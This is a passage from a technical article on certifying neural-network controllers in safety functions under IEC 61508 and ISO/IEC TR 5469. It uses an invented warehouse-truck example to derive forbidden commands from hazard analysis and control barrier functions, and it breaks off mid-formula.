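# Forbidden action spaces and simulation evidence for learned controllers in safety functions

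## Safety integrity levels and learned controllers

Functional safety is the part of a machine's safety that depends on control equipment working correctly, such as a light curtain that stops a press when someone reaches into it or a pressure switch that shuts down a reactor. Engineers call each of these tasks a safety function: it brings equipment to a safe state, or keeps it there, with respect to a specific hazardous event. IEC 61508, the general international standard for functional safety, sets a numerical limit on how often each safety function may fail. Suppliers must provide evidence that their equipment stays within that limit.

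That evidence is hard to produce for a learned controller because machine learning, rather than a programmer, determines how it maps inputs to commands, so there are no written rules to check its behaviour against. The mapping stays fixed once the controller enters service. One proposal is to check the controller's commands without examining its internal workings. Engineers list the commands that the controller must never give in each condition (its forbidden action space), then simulate the controller across the conditions it will meet and show that it never gives a forbidden command. The value of this demonstration depends on the size of the numerical limit and on how the standards treat learned components.

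### Four levels on two scales

IEC 61508 grades safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL), from SIL 1, the lowest, to SIL 4. Each level sets a range of tolerated failure, which is measured in one of two ways depending on how often the function is needed. *Functional Safety* (Lundteigen, 2026), a compendium for engineering students in Norway, puts the boundary at one demand a year. For functions with fewer demands, which operate in low-demand mode, the measure is the average probability of failure on demand (PFD). For functions with one or more demands a year, and those that run continuously as part of normal operation, it is the average frequency of dangerous failures per hour (PFH).

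| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

A function with a PFD of 0.005 lies in the SIL 2 band and fails, on average, once in 200 demands. The rate of hazardous events is the demand rate multiplied by the PFD, so if there is one demand a year, a hazardous event occurs on average once in 200 years. On the per-hour scale, 10⁻⁶ means one dangerous failure in a million hours, or about 114 years of continuous operation. The values in the two columns differ by a factor of ten thousand because a year has roughly that many hours (8,760), which makes them about equally strict at one demand a year.

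A safety integrity level applies to a single safety function, not to the whole machine. Analysts derive it from the risk that remains without the function and the risk that the operator, the regulator or society will accept. They record the result in the safety requirements specification (SRS), which states what each safety function must do and how dependably. Lundteigen describes the SRS as mandatory, and the owner must keep it current for as long as the equipment exists.

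### A driverless truck

In this example, which is invented along with its figures, a driverless truck carries pallets through a warehouse where people also walk. Conventional software plans the route and steers. A small neural network, whose training ended before delivery, sets only the acceleration. Ten times a second, it receives the truck's speed, the weight of the load and the distances that a laser scanner measures ahead, and outputs an acceleration between −2 m/s² (full braking) and +1 m/s². The truck's top speed is 2 m/s, a little above a brisk walk.

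The truck's operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions its makers designed it for: level concrete floors, dry or damp; loads of up to 1,000 kg; normal warehouse lighting; and aisles shared with pedestrians and manned forklifts. Ramps, ice and the yard outside are not part of the ODD. The SRS requires that the truck not strike a person, and the assumed level for this requirement is SIL 2. A real project would take the level from its own risk analysis and from any standard that governs the vehicle.

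People cross the truck's path many times in a shift and the controller acts continuously, so the hourly scale applies, on which SIL 2 means between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour. Using the demand scale instead would be a serious mistake. Suppose the truck meets ten people an hour. A controller that failed in one encounter out of a thousand would be at the strict end of the SIL 2 range on the demand scale, but it would fail dangerously once every hundred hours, ten thousand times the highest rate that SIL 2 allows on the hourly scale. To stay under 10⁻⁶ per hour, it can fail in no more than one encounter out of ten million. The simulations have to support that figure, and the number of simulations needed is a statistical question.

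### Failures that engineers calculate and failures that they prevent

Reliability engineers calculate the SIL figures for hardware failures caused by wear, heat or chance damage. Components of one type fail at a roughly steady rate, which manufacturers and plant owners know from their records. If a single valve develops hidden dangerous faults at a rate of λ per hour, and technicians test it every τ hours, its PFD is about λτ/2. With λ at 10⁻⁶ and a yearly test, the PFD is about 0.0044, which is inside the SIL 2 band, and testing every six months instead would halve it.

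Software has no such rate because it does not wear out. A mistake in it produces the same wrong output each time the same circumstances recur. Functional safety engineers call this a systematic failure. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on AI in functional safety, defines it as a failure with a deterministic link to a cause that only a change to the design, the manufacturing process, the procedures or the documentation can remove. The Bureau of Indian Standards reissued the report's full text unchanged as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024).

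IEC 61508 therefore controls software faults through the way people write the software. Developers work down from the SRS to a software specification, an architecture, modules and finally code, then back up through module tests, integration tests and validation, comparing the product at each stage with the document that called for it. The SIL determines how strict the work must be. In the extract Lundteigen gives, the standard highly recommends a strongly typed programming language at every SIL, but automated checking of error-prone language features only at SIL 3 and SIL 4. In the manual for one of its safety controllers, ABB allows a graphical language for step-by-step sequences only up to SIL 2.

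This process does not produce a failure rate for the software. Lundteigen notes that PFD and PFH do not cover every type of failure, which is one reason for using SILs alongside them. Where no calculation is possible, the SIL sets the amount of effort required. Programmable controllers once met much the same distrust. In the 1980s, engineers objected that software was less transparent than relays, that its faults could stay hidden for years, and that nobody had an accepted method for building it. Industry responded with a disciplined process, which it published in 1998 as the first edition of IEC 61508.

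### Where a learned controller leaves the process

That process begins with a specification, but machine learning starts without a complete one. According to TR 5469, the choice of training data and the loss function (the score that training tries to minimise) take the place of a formal description of behaviour. The truck's SRS forbids striking a person, but no document specifies what the network should command at 1.4 m/s with someone half hidden behind a rack three metres ahead, so a reviewer has no individual statement to trace to a part of the design.

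Conventional designers also give each identified risk its own countermeasure and keep the countermeasures separate so that they can verify each one alone. They cannot do this with a neural network. Suppose the truck brakes late for crouching people in trials. An engineer who retrains the network with a thousand added recordings of crouching people changes the same parameters that govern braking for standing people, so the earlier test results may no longer hold. The engineer also cannot isolate the part of the network that handles crouching people and test it separately.

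Learned controllers are also difficult to test. In ordinary software, the structure of the code partly matches the structure of the problem. A rule for damp floors tends to have its own branch, so tests that exercise every branch also exercise most of the rules. According to TR 5469, deep neural networks typically have no branching statements. One run of the truck's controller executes nearly all of its code, so 100 per cent coverage provides almost no information about how it behaves on other inputs. Testing every input is also infeasible, because twenty distance readings with a hundred possible values each give 10⁴⁰ combinations, before speed and load are included.

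All of this concerns the trained parameters. Existing methods cover the matrix multiplication libraries, the compiler and the processor, which are ordinary engineering products.

Statistics offer a way to assess the parameters. The truck's network always gives the same command for the same inputs, so its errors fit the definition of systematic. But the inputs arrive in an unpredictable order in the warehouse, so the errors occur at some average rate, which testers can try to estimate. Statistical assumptions of this kind have usually been applied to hardware and to software with a long record of use, and TR 5469 describes extending them in this way as relatively novel. The rate holds only for the mix of situations in which it was measured, so the same network would have a different failure rate in a busier warehouse.

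### How far the existing standards exclude AI

In the current edition of IEC 61508, from 2010, Part 3 (software) has a table that grades architectural techniques, including AI, for each SIL. This is narrower than the ban on AI that safety engineers often attribute to the standard. *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a blog post by the chip maker Analog Devices, gives the grade for AI as neutral at SIL 1 and "not recommended" at every higher level, and treats it as guidance on AI in general. Lundteigen goes further and writes that the 2010 edition does not permit AI.

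TR 5469 gives the entry's full title as "Artificial intelligence – fault correction". The entry appears among techniques for detecting and surviving faults at run time, such as error-detecting codes, repeated attempts and graceful degradation. As worded, it therefore discourages designers from using AI to correct faults in a running system, which is different from using a network to set a truck's acceleration. The matching clause in Part 7 of the standard, which Analog Devices quotes, is even mildly favourable to AI, describing it as an efficient support for supervisory actions in diverse channels of a system.

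The narrow reading of the entry on fault correction gives a supplier limited help, because Lundteigen's case also rests on the properties that the software part as a whole aims at. These include a correct specification, freedom from design faults, simplicity and predictable behaviour, and she explains why each is difficult to achieve with a trained system. The truck's controller would still have to meet those demands at SIL 2 if the entry were removed. IEC is reviewing the entry for a future edition.

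IEC 61511, the version of the standard for process industries such as chemicals, has a plainer exclusion. Kenexis' *Artificial Intelligence in Safety Systems is Coming*, an undated article from a safety consultancy, quotes the condition that "the system does not use artificial intelligence or dynamic reconfiguration". This condition applies only to configuring general-purpose programmable systems for safety use, and the process-industry standard does not cover warehouse trucks. The reason Kenexis gives for such exclusions applies more widely: AI techniques do not come out of a systematic design process, and people cannot follow how the resulting system reaches its decisions.

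### Usage levels and technology classes

TR 5469 uses a grid instead of the single question of whether AI is allowed. One axis is the usage level, which depends on what the AI does in relation to the safety function. The truck examples in the table are illustrations and do not come from TR 5469.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example on the truck |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Works inside the safety-related system, where it can make the function's decisions automatically | The network alone decides when to brake for a person |
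| A2 | Works inside the system without making those decisions | A network looks for signs of a dirty scanner |
| B1 | Serves only in development, for a function that can decide automatically | An AI tool proposes the braking thresholds that conventional code applies |
| B2 | Serves only in development, with no automated decision by the function | An AI tool helps to develop a warning display for a human supervisor |
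| C | Stands outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly | The network drives while a separate function protects people |
| D | Stands outside and, through segregation, has no effect on it | A network on its own computer forecasts battery wear |

The other axis is the technology class. Class I covers technology that engineers can develop and review with the existing functional safety standards. Class II covers technology for which those standards are not fully sufficient, but engineers can identify additional requirements and methods that reduce risk enough. Class III covers technology for which engineers cannot identify such requirements and methods. One component may contain elements of different classes. For example, the C++ libraries beneath a neural network can be class I while the trained model above them is class II or III.

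The existing standards apply to class I at every usage level and to all classes at level D. At levels A1 to C, class II needs what TR 5469 calls an appropriate set of requirements, which the developer assembles from established risk-reduction concepts and the report's survey of testing and design methods. When the report appeared, nobody knew of a sufficient set for class III at these levels. Levels A1 to C also assume that learning has ended before the system enters service, as it has on the truck.

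If safety depends on the network alone, the network is at level A1. Adding a guard can move it to level C, provided that the network's failure is then no longer critical to the acceptable level of risk. The guard is a separate, conventionally engineered function that checks each command and blocks or replaces forbidden ones. The network's driving would still affect how often the guard has to act.

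The class is harder to settle because it depends on whether adequate methods exist as well as on what the technology is. Two engineers can therefore agree on every fact about the network and still classify it differently. A supplier who offers a forbidden action space and simulation results is in effect arguing for class II. The forbidden action space defines properties that the controller must have, and the simulations are the method for checking them. If an assessor finds the method inadequate and no other is available, the network is class III, and the grid has no route for it at A1. A later clause of TR 5469 allows statistical evaluation as part of the justification for class III as well as class II, but it does not specify how much weight to give that evaluation.

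A supplier also cannot get a truck certified against the grid, because TR 5469 is a technical report, which provides information but sets no requirements.

### Two standards still in preparation

Standards committees are working on two documents that would formally include class II. One is the third edition of IEC 61508. The catalogue record for Part 1, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026), lists the edition as in development, with the final vote closing on 13 November 2026. IEC lists the same closing date for Part 3, which covers software. The 61508 Association, an industry group that takes part in the revision, expects publication in early 2027 (*Standards Development*). Until then, the 2010 edition remains in force.

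The drafts released for comment in 2025 show how the standard is intended to treat AI. The scope of Part 1, published on the website of BSI, the British standards body, covers class I software outright and class II software in combination with additional requirements from ISO/IEC TS 22440. Class III appears only in a note that the SIL concept can apply to the hardware running software of any class. Under that text, a supplier could claim SIL 2 for the computer inside the truck but would have no basis for claiming it for a class III network running on that computer.

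The draft scope of Part 3 is less clear. As BSI reproduces it, the sentence applies the part to class I, then names classes II and III without a verb, so readers cannot tell whether the part covers them. In its summary of changes for the finished Part 1, IEC describes the treatment of AI as a clarification of scope with references to outside guidance. The substantive rules for learned software will therefore have to come from elsewhere.

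They would come from TS 22440, a technical specification, which unlike a technical report can contain requirements. *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, describes the first part of TS 22440 as setting requirements for AI within safety functions, for conventional functions that keep an AI system safe, and for AI tools used in development. These requirements are meant for use alongside the existing safety standards. BSI's scope for the series covers all types of AI technology unless the text specifies otherwise, with particular detail on machine learning, but this breadth does not by itself supply the missing methods for class III.

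The series is also some way from completion. The record for its third part, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, shows a committee draft whose comment period ended on 11 April 2026. For class II, one draft therefore refers to another, and a supplier putting a class II controller into a safety function today has to assemble its own requirements and persuade an assessor that they are enough.

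### Forbidden commands and safe commands

"Forbidden action space" is a descriptive phrase that does not come from these standards. TR 5469 describes the complement, a "safe subset of the action space" that limits the controller in one of its architectures for AI components. Engineers may fix that subset in advance or have a supervisory function work it out during operation.

Suppose the truck is moving at 2 m/s and a person stands 2 m ahead. To stop within a distance d from a speed v, the truck must brake at v²/(2d) or harder, which here is 1 m/s². Ignoring delays and safety margins, the commands from −2 to −1 m/s² are safe and everything above −1 m/s² is forbidden. Either list determines the other if the full range of commands is known. At 1 m/s, the required braking falls to 0.25 m/s² and the boundary moves to −0.25 m/s², so neither list can be a fixed table.

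TR 5469 warns that simple limits can restrain a learned component so much that it merely copies the limiter, leaving no reason to use machine learning. If the analysts overlook a command, a list of safe commands forbids it, and the truck stops unnecessarily. A list of forbidden commands permits it, and a simulation that checks only for listed commands will pass it.

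## Deriving forbidden actions from the hazard analysis

Analysts who compile a list of forbidden commands therefore need a systematic way to find the dangerous ones. The standards already fix the order of the work. In the process-industry standard, IEC 61511, IEC (2017) puts the hazard and risk assessment first, then the allocation of safety functions to layers of protection, then the SRS. For a learned controller, the path from a hazard to an SRS entry has five steps:

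1. Name the harm to prevent and the hazard, which is the state of the equipment that can lead to it.
2. List every command the controller can give, including "no change".
3. List the conditions that can make a command dangerous, such as a person ahead or a loose load.
4. Judge each command in each combination of conditions.
5. Rewrite each dangerous command as a requirement, with a safe alternative, a response time and a SIL.

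*RL-STPA* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2026) follows the rule that a hazard is a state that the system should never be in and that leads to a loss in some worst-case environment. "The truck is moving near people" fails the first condition, because the truck has to move near people to be useful. "The truck is moving towards a person and can no longer stop in time" meets both conditions, and engineers can calculate when that state begins.

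### Two ways to search for dangerous commands

In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a method from the chemical industry, a team takes one design parameter at a time and applies a fixed set of guide words, such as "no", "more", "less", "reverse", "early" and "late". For each deviation, the team asks what could cause it and what would follow. For the truck's acceleration command, "less" could mean braking too weakly to stop in time, "more" could mean braking so hard that the pallet slides off, and "reverse" could mean accelerating towards a person. The guide words describe deviations from an intended value, but the truck's network has no intended value, so the team has to judge "more" and "less" against the limits set by the hazard.

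Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) starts from the commands. Its premise is that accidents come from inadequate control, which can occur even when every component works as designed. Analysts draw the controllers, the commands they send and the feedback they receive, then look for unsafe control actions. In the *STPA Handbook* (2018), Nancy Leveson and John Thomas define an unsafe control action as one that "in a particular context and worst-case environment, will lead to a hazard". Analysts assume the worst case, so they don't count on safeguards. Late braking stays on the truck's list even if a guard would probably catch it.

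The context must describe the actual state of the world, regardless of what the controller detects. If the truck's rule applied only "when the scanner reports a person", driving into a person the scanner missed would not violate it.

Analysts can find the contexts by listing every combination of the relevant variables' values. The slides *Generating Executable Software Requirements Through Hazard Analysis* illustrate this with train doors, where the train is moving or stopped, and at a platform or not aligned with one. For the truck, three yes-or-no variables (whether it is moving, whether a person is ahead and whether the load is loose) give eight contexts. With three commands (accelerate, hold speed and brake hard), analysts have 24 cases to judge, and each further yes-or-no variable doubles that number.

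### Four kinds of unsafe control action

Leveson and Thomas distinguish four kinds, which they illustrate with the automatic brakes of an aircraft.

| Kind | Aircraft brakes | Truck |
|---|---|---|
| Not given when needed | No braking during the landing roll | A person stands 2 m ahead, and the network holds its speed at 2 m/s |
| Given when harmful | Braking during a normal take-off | With nobody ahead, the network brakes at 2 m/s², and a loose pallet slides off towards someone walking alongside |
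| Too early, too late or out of order | Braking starts too long after touchdown | Braking starts 0.8 s after a person steps out 2 m ahead, when only 0.4 m is left |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | Braking ends before the aircraft has slowed to taxi speed | The network releases the brake at 1 m/s because the person has bent down below the scanner's beam |

The category "given when harmful" includes commands of the wrong strength or direction, such as braking too weakly to avoid a person or accelerating towards them.

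Senczyszyn and colleagues expect similar faults in learned controllers but look for them by experiment. They run the trained controller of a simulated delivery drone with disturbances such as sensor noise, a view up to half blocked and actuator delays of up to five time steps. Such experiments show how one particular network fails, but the truck's forbidden list should still apply after the supplier retrains the network. The list should therefore come from the hazards, and the experiments can then supplement it.

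### Omissions

Harmful commands are easy to prohibit. The SRS specifies the command and the condition, and testers check whether the controller ever gives that command under that condition. A failure to brake is harder to prohibit because there may be no command to specify. If the truck's list contains only "do not accelerate towards a person", a network that holds 2 m/s until it hits someone does not violate the list.

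The hazard analysis should treat "continue as before" as a command. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) does this for a robot that meets an object in its path. It lists the robot's options as continuing at the same speed, continuing more slowly, changing path, or stopping to wait. If the object is really there, it classes continuing at the same speed as hazardous, whether or not the robot has noticed the object. In another of its examples, an insulin pump can do harm by keeping the infusion rate constant while the patient's blood sugar rises.

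For the truck, a command of zero means "hold speed", so forbidding zero when a person stands 2 m ahead also forbids the omission. This does not cover a frozen computer that outputs nothing while the motor electronics keep applying the last command. To cover that case, the SRS can require that a missing command be treated as a repeat of the last one. Testers can then check the repeated command against the list of forbidden actions.

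Stopping is not always safe either. Hawkins and colleagues point out that a waiting robot may obstruct others and that a car stopping for a nonexistent cyclist may be hit from behind.

Prohibitions from different hazards can also conflict. Suppose a loose load slides when the truck brakes harder than 1.5 m/s². At 2 m/s, the truck must brake at 1.67 m/s² or harder to avoid hitting a person 1.2 m ahead. One rule forbids acceleration commands below −1.5 m/s² and the other forbids those above −1.67 m/s², so no command is permitted. The analysts have to resolve the conflict before testing begins, either by ranking the two hazards or by changing the design, for example by lowering the top speed for loose loads.

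### Timing and duration

Late braking is hard to capture in a rule about single commands. When a person steps out 2 m ahead of a truck moving at 2 m/s, full braking has to begin within 0.5 s, because the truck travels 1 m in that time and needs the remaining metre to stop. The first command after the person appears may still be based on an earlier scan, so a rule that counted it as a violation would fail every possible controller. But if the rule required only that the truck be braking at impact, a controller that started braking after 0.8 s would pass. The rule therefore has to set a time limit, for example by requiring the truck to be braking hard enough within 0.3 s, or three commands, of the person entering its path.

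The rule against ending braking too soon has to take earlier commands into account. Once the controller has braked for a person, it must not command zero or positive acceleration until the truck has stopped or the path has been clear for one second. Commands that are harmless alone can also be hazardous in sequence. Switching repeatedly between +1 and −2 m/s² in an empty aisle can shake a load loose, so the SRS may need to limit how far the command can change in a tenth of a second, with an exception for emergencies. Testers can check all these rules one command at a time if they add a timer and the previous commands to the truck's recorded state.

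### Where the entry fits in the SRS

Lundteigen reproduces a list of 29 items that an SRS must contain under IEC 61511, and she treats it as valid for IEC 61508 too. The items include the safe state for each function, the sources of demand and how often they arise, the response time, the SIL, and the trip points, which are the measured values at which the function must act. In her gas detector example, the lower alarm limit is at most 20 per cent of the concentration at which the gas can explode, and the detector must respond in under 5 seconds.

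Of the 29 items, the closest to a list of forbidden commands is the requirement that the SRS address dangerous combinations of output states, such as two valves that must never be open together. The truck's network has a single output, so the dangerous combination is between that output and the situation around the truck. A forbidden action entry fits under this item, with references to the safe state, response time and trip points. The items apply to trucks, although the list was not written for them. Lundteigen also gives an example outline for a software SRS, drawn up with help from Microsoft's Copilot. The test criterion and the ODD limits belong in its places for verification criteria and assumptions.

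To avoid ambiguity, Hawkins and colleagues suggest writing requirements in fixed sentence patterns, such as "While [state], when [trigger], the system shall [response]." The template below puts the same information in separate fields and adds others that a tester needs.

| Field | Entry for the truck |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The truck is moving towards a person and can no longer stop in time |
| Condition | The truck is moving and a person is in its path, 3 m ahead or less, whether or not the scanner has detected them |
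| Forbidden commands | Acceleration, zero, and any braking too weak to stop the truck short of the person; a missing command counts as a repeat of the last one |
| Required command instead | Braking strong enough to stop short of the person, or full braking if even that is too weak; no release until the truck has stopped or the path has been clear for 1 s |
| Response time | 0.3 s from the start of the condition |
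| ODD limits | Level concrete floor, dry or damp; load up to 1,000 kg; normal warehouse lighting; speed up to 2 m/s |
| SIL | SIL 2 on the hourly scale |
| Test criterion | No forbidden command later than 0.3 s after the condition begins, and no early release of the brake, in any simulated run within the ODD |

At top speed, the truck travels 0.6 m during the response time and another 1 m under full braking, so it needs 1.6 m to stop. It will hit a person who steps out 1 m ahead even if the controller follows the entry. Only a lower speed beforehand can prevent this, so places where people can step out at close range need another entry. At speed v, the truck needs 0.3v + v²/4 metres to stop, or 0.91 m at 1.4 m/s. The new entry would therefore forbid any command that takes the truck above 1.4 m/s next to the open end of a rack.

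### Requirements on a reinforcement learning component

In *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025) argue that it is difficult to sort individual commands into safe and unsafe ones in reinforcement learning, where a controller learns by trial and error to maximise a reward. Engineers usually do not know how states and actions relate, because that is what the controller is there to learn. The researchers therefore argue that engineers should judge sequences of steps instead.

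AMLAS-RL adapts an existing method of building safety cases for machine learning. Its first stage collects the safety requirements that the hazard analysis has assigned to the learned component, and its second stage translates them into terms that the component's developers can use. For an object detector, the second stage turns a requirement on the whole system into acceptable rates of missed and false detections. A reinforcement learning controller acts on the system directly, so its requirements are largely the same as the system's.

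Their example is a simulated delivery vehicle that must reach a goal while avoiding an obstacle and limiting its time in eight zones that could damage the cargo. A HAZOP found a substantial risk to the cargo after a total of about 20 time steps in the zones. The team set three requirements:

- The vehicle reaches the goal before its energy runs out with a probability of at least 0.6.
- It spends no more than 20 time steps in an unsafe zone.
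- It collides with the obstacle with a probability of no more than 0.1 per mission.

The second stage passes all three requirements on unchanged because the controller sets the speed of both wheels and so has complete control of the vehicle. The team also marks the zone and collision limits as violations that conflict with the aim of reaching the goal. The developers later add both to the reward as penalties of 0.1 for each step in a zone and 10 for a collision.

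None of these requirements specifies a forbidden command. A list of forbidden individual commands would not work for the zone limit, because the step that breaks the limit may be identical to the 20 before it. The objection is therefore sound for harm that accumulates, but it is weaker for the truck, where speed and distance largely determine which commands still leave room to stop. The truck's network also controls only acceleration. Imrie and colleagues note that how far a component's requirements overlap with the system's depends on how much the component controls, so here the analysts do have to translate, dividing "do not strike a person" between the network, the steering and the route planner.

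A requirement can also be weakened when it is turned into a test. The zone limit is 20 steps, but the published results give the average time in a zone. In the developers' trials the average was 15.94 steps, so many missions could still have exceeded 20. When the vehicle started close to the obstacle, even the average exceeded the limit, at 23.48.

### Hazards that the analysis misses

Leveson and Thomas call their four kinds of unsafe control action "provably complete". That completeness applies to the ways a command can be unsafe, but analysts can still overlook a context. Suppose nobody thinks of a worker who reaches between the pallet on a stationary truck and the rack beside it. The worker is not in the truck's path, so the entry above does not apply, and a command of +0.5 m/s² is permitted. If the network issues that command and the truck crushes the worker's arm, no simulation would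 count it as a violation, and no guard built from the same list would block it.

Hawkins and colleagues suggest checking the list of hazardous scenarios through an independent review by a qualified person, or through further analysis such as simulating scenarios to explore other situations and outcomes. Reviewers are well placed to find faults in what is already written down, such as an unsafe command that matches no hazard on the list, which may mean a hazard is missing, or a requirement whose meaning has changed. In the formulas that Imrie and colleagues print for their vehicle, the codes for reaching the goal and hitting the obstacle are swapped, so the first formula literally requires a collision in at least 60 per cent of missions. This is probably a misprint, because their results fit the intended meaning, but the same mistake in a test script could let a dangerous controller pass the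 test.

Two teams working separately can estimate how much both have missed. Suppose one finds 40 dangerous commands and the other finds 30, with 24 on both lists. The second team found 60 per cent of the first team's commands. If it also found 60 per cent of all dangerous commands, the total is 50. Together the teams have 46, so about four remain. This assumes the teams' oversights are independent. If both picture people only as standing upright in front of a single truck, they will miss the same cases, and more than four will remain. Fleets are a known concern. The University of York's *Identifying hazardous system behaviour*, which applies STPA to automated vehicles at a quarry, leaves open whether the method can deal with behaviour that emerges when several systems work together.

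Incident records can reveal hazards that analysts did not foresee, but they often miss rare events. A hundred trucks that each run 5,000 hours a year accumulate 500,000 hours. An event with an average rate of one per million hours, the upper limit for SIL 2, has a 39 per cent chance (1 − e^(−0.5)) of occurring in that year. Records from manned forklifts also leave out dangers that drivers avoid without thinking, such as when a driver sees an arm behind the pallet and waits.

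## Defining the forbidden action space so that it can be tested

The truck's SRS entry forbids any braking too weak to stop the truck short of a person. Before test software can apply this rule, engineers must turn it into a deterministic calculation. Its inputs are the command and the state x, the set of quantities the rule depends on. For the truck, x includes the gap d to the nearest person in its path, the speed v and the deceleration the floor allows. The forbidden action space F(x) is the part of the command range, −2 to +1 m/s², that the network must not use in state x. The rest of the range is the permitted set.

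A command given in state x is a violation if it lies in F(x). *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning with Reduced Conservativeness* (Hadjiloizou, Welle et al., 2026) defines the same kind of check as a function of state and command that returns 1 for safe and 0 for unsafe. At ten commands a second, an hour of simulated driving produces 36,000 results, if the simulator records every quantity in x with each command.

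### Fixed limits, state limits and sequence limits

The simplest F(x) is the same in every state. If the warehouse treated every load as loose, the SRS could forbid braking harder than 1.5 m/s² at all times, and the test would be a single comparison that needs no model of the truck. A fixed limit cannot protect people, though, because it would have to require braking in every state, and the truck would never move.

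Driver-assistance systems often use fixed rules of thumb such as a two-second gap to the car ahead. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, find that such rules can be too cautious or too optimistic. At 25 m/s, a two-second gap is 50 m, while the gaps they calculate range from 1.4 m to 727 m, depending on how hard each car can brake.

Limits that depend on the state avoid this problem but need more data. For example, the limit "Do not exceed 1.4 m/s next to the open end of a rack" requires a record of the speed and of where the rack ends are.

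Limits on the rate or sequence of commands can delay braking, and x has to include earlier commands and timers to express them. Suppose the SRS allows the command to change by at most 0.5 m/s² per cycle. A truck accelerating at +1 m/s² then needs six cycles to reach −2 m/s², and at top speed it covers about a metre before full braking begins. The SRS therefore has to define the exception for emergencies as exactly as the limit.

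### Recoverability

All these limits can miss a command that does no immediate harm but leads to a state from which no later command can avoid the hazard. A recoverability rule forbids such commands.

In a simplified example, the truck moves across a floor marked in squares. At each step, it changes its speed by −1, 0 or +1 squares per step and then moves that many squares at its new speed. It is travelling at speed 2, with four free squares between it and a person. If it accelerates to speed 3, one free square remains. At the next step it can slow only to speed 2, which takes it two squares forward and into the person. If it holds speed 2, two free squares remain, and it can slow to 1 and then to 0, stopping with one free square left. The rule therefore forbids accelerating and permits holding speed.

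A computer can find the forbidden commands by working backwards from collisions. It marks every collision state, then every state in which all commands can lead to a marked state, and repeats the second step until it finds no more. Any command that can lead to a marked state is forbidden. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux, 2025) applies this condition to robots in grid worlds, allowing a command only if every possible next state, however improbable, has a safe continuation. The result depends on the model including every possible next state.

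### The truck's rule

The real truck moves continuously, so engineers need a formula rather than a grid. Suppose it has an independent stop, a conventional brake circuit separate from the network. Once triggered, the circuit takes 0.5 s to act and then slows the truck at b m/s². On a dry floor b is 1.5, which is gentle enough to keep a loose load in place. The rule is that after every control cycle (T = 0.1 s), the independent stop must still be able to halt the truck short of the person. An acceleration a is forbidden if

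d − vT − aT²/2 < 0.5(v + aT) + (v + aT)²/(2b)

The left side is the gap remaining at the end of the cycle. The right side is the distance the truck covers while the stop takes effect, plus its braking distance. Moving all the travel terms to one side gives the total gap each command needs, which the table shows for a truck at 2 m/s.

| Command (m/s²) | Gap needed, dry floor (b = 1.5) | Gap needed, wet floor (b = 0.8) |
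|---|---|---|
| +1 | 2.73 m | 4.01 m |
| 0 | 2.53 m | 3.70 m |
| −0.8 | 2.38 m | 3.46 m |
| −1.5 | 2.26 m | The tyres cannot grip this hard |

With a person 2.6 m ahead on a dry floor, a command of +1 m/s² is forbidden and 0 is permitted, with the boundary at about +0.35 m/s². The +1 command would take the truck past its top speed of 2 m/s, and the rule forbids it without assuming that a speed limiter will intervene.

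The simpler rule of braking at v²/(2d) or harder would require at least 0.77 m/s² here, and some braking even with the person 50 m away. Under the recoverability rule, the truck can delay braking until further delay would be dangerous.

The formula also shows that the 3 m threshold in the SRS entry is too short. The entry applies when a person is 3 m ahead or less, but on a wet floor at the worst end of the ODD's "damp" range, the truck must not even hold 2 m/s with less than 3.7 m of clear floor. The formula should replace the threshold.

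### When every command is forbidden

With the person 2.6 m ahead on the wet floor, braking at 0.8 m/s² breaks the rule because stopping takes 3.46 m. Every other command also breaks the rule, so the permitted set is empty. A test script would then record a violation whatever the network did, and the best and worst responses would get the same result.

The truck may still be able to avoid a collision when the permitted set is empty. If it immediately brakes at 0.8 m/s², it stops in 2.5 m, 10 cm short of the person. But it has no back-up, because the independent stop would act too late if the network failed. The SRS has to specify the command for these states, here the hardest braking the floor allows, and classify anything weaker as a violation. Testers should also count how often the truck enters such a state, since it has no back-up while it is there.

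A truck that obeys the rule does not drive itself into this position. If the last command was permitted, the independent stop could still halt the truck. If the network now brakes at b for one cycle, the stopping distance shrinks by 0.5bT more than the gap does, or 7.5 cm on a dry floor. Braking at b is therefore always permitted in the next cycle, and the same reasoning applies to each cycle until the truck stops.

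The permitted set becomes empty only if something breaks this chain, such as a person stepping out or a dry floor turning wet. A rate limit can break it too, by preventing the network from reaching −b within one cycle. The guarantee that Jin and colleagues prove similarly requires the robot to start in a state that has a safe continuation.

### Invariant sets and control barrier functions

The truck's rule is one case of a general method that keeps a system inside an invariant set, a region it never leaves as long as its controller gives only permitted commands. For the truck, this set contains the states with h(x) ≥ 0, where h(x) = d − 0.5v − v²/(2b) is the distance to spare if someone triggered the independent stop now. *On the Degree of Safety* (2026) calls a set controlled invariant if some controller could keep the system inside it, and forward invariant if a particular controller does.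 F(x) needs a controlled invariant set, because otherwise the truck could reach a state where no command is permitted. Simulation then tests whether the trained network keeps the truck inside the set.

Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, trace the mathematics to Nagumo, who showed in the 1940s that a set of this kind is invariant exactly when h never falls at its boundary. A rule that applied only at the boundary would let the truck approach at any rate and then demand a sudden response. A control barrier function extends the condition to the whole set. It is a function h, positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge, for which some available command always satisfies

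dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

Here α is a strictly increasing function with α(0) = 0, so h can fall quickly far from the edge but only slowly close to it, and it cannot fall at all at the edge. If α(h) = γh, the spare distance h shrinks no faster than the exponential h₀e^(−γt), which never reaches zero.

For the truck, dh/dt = −v − a(0.5 + v/b), so the condition permits every command with

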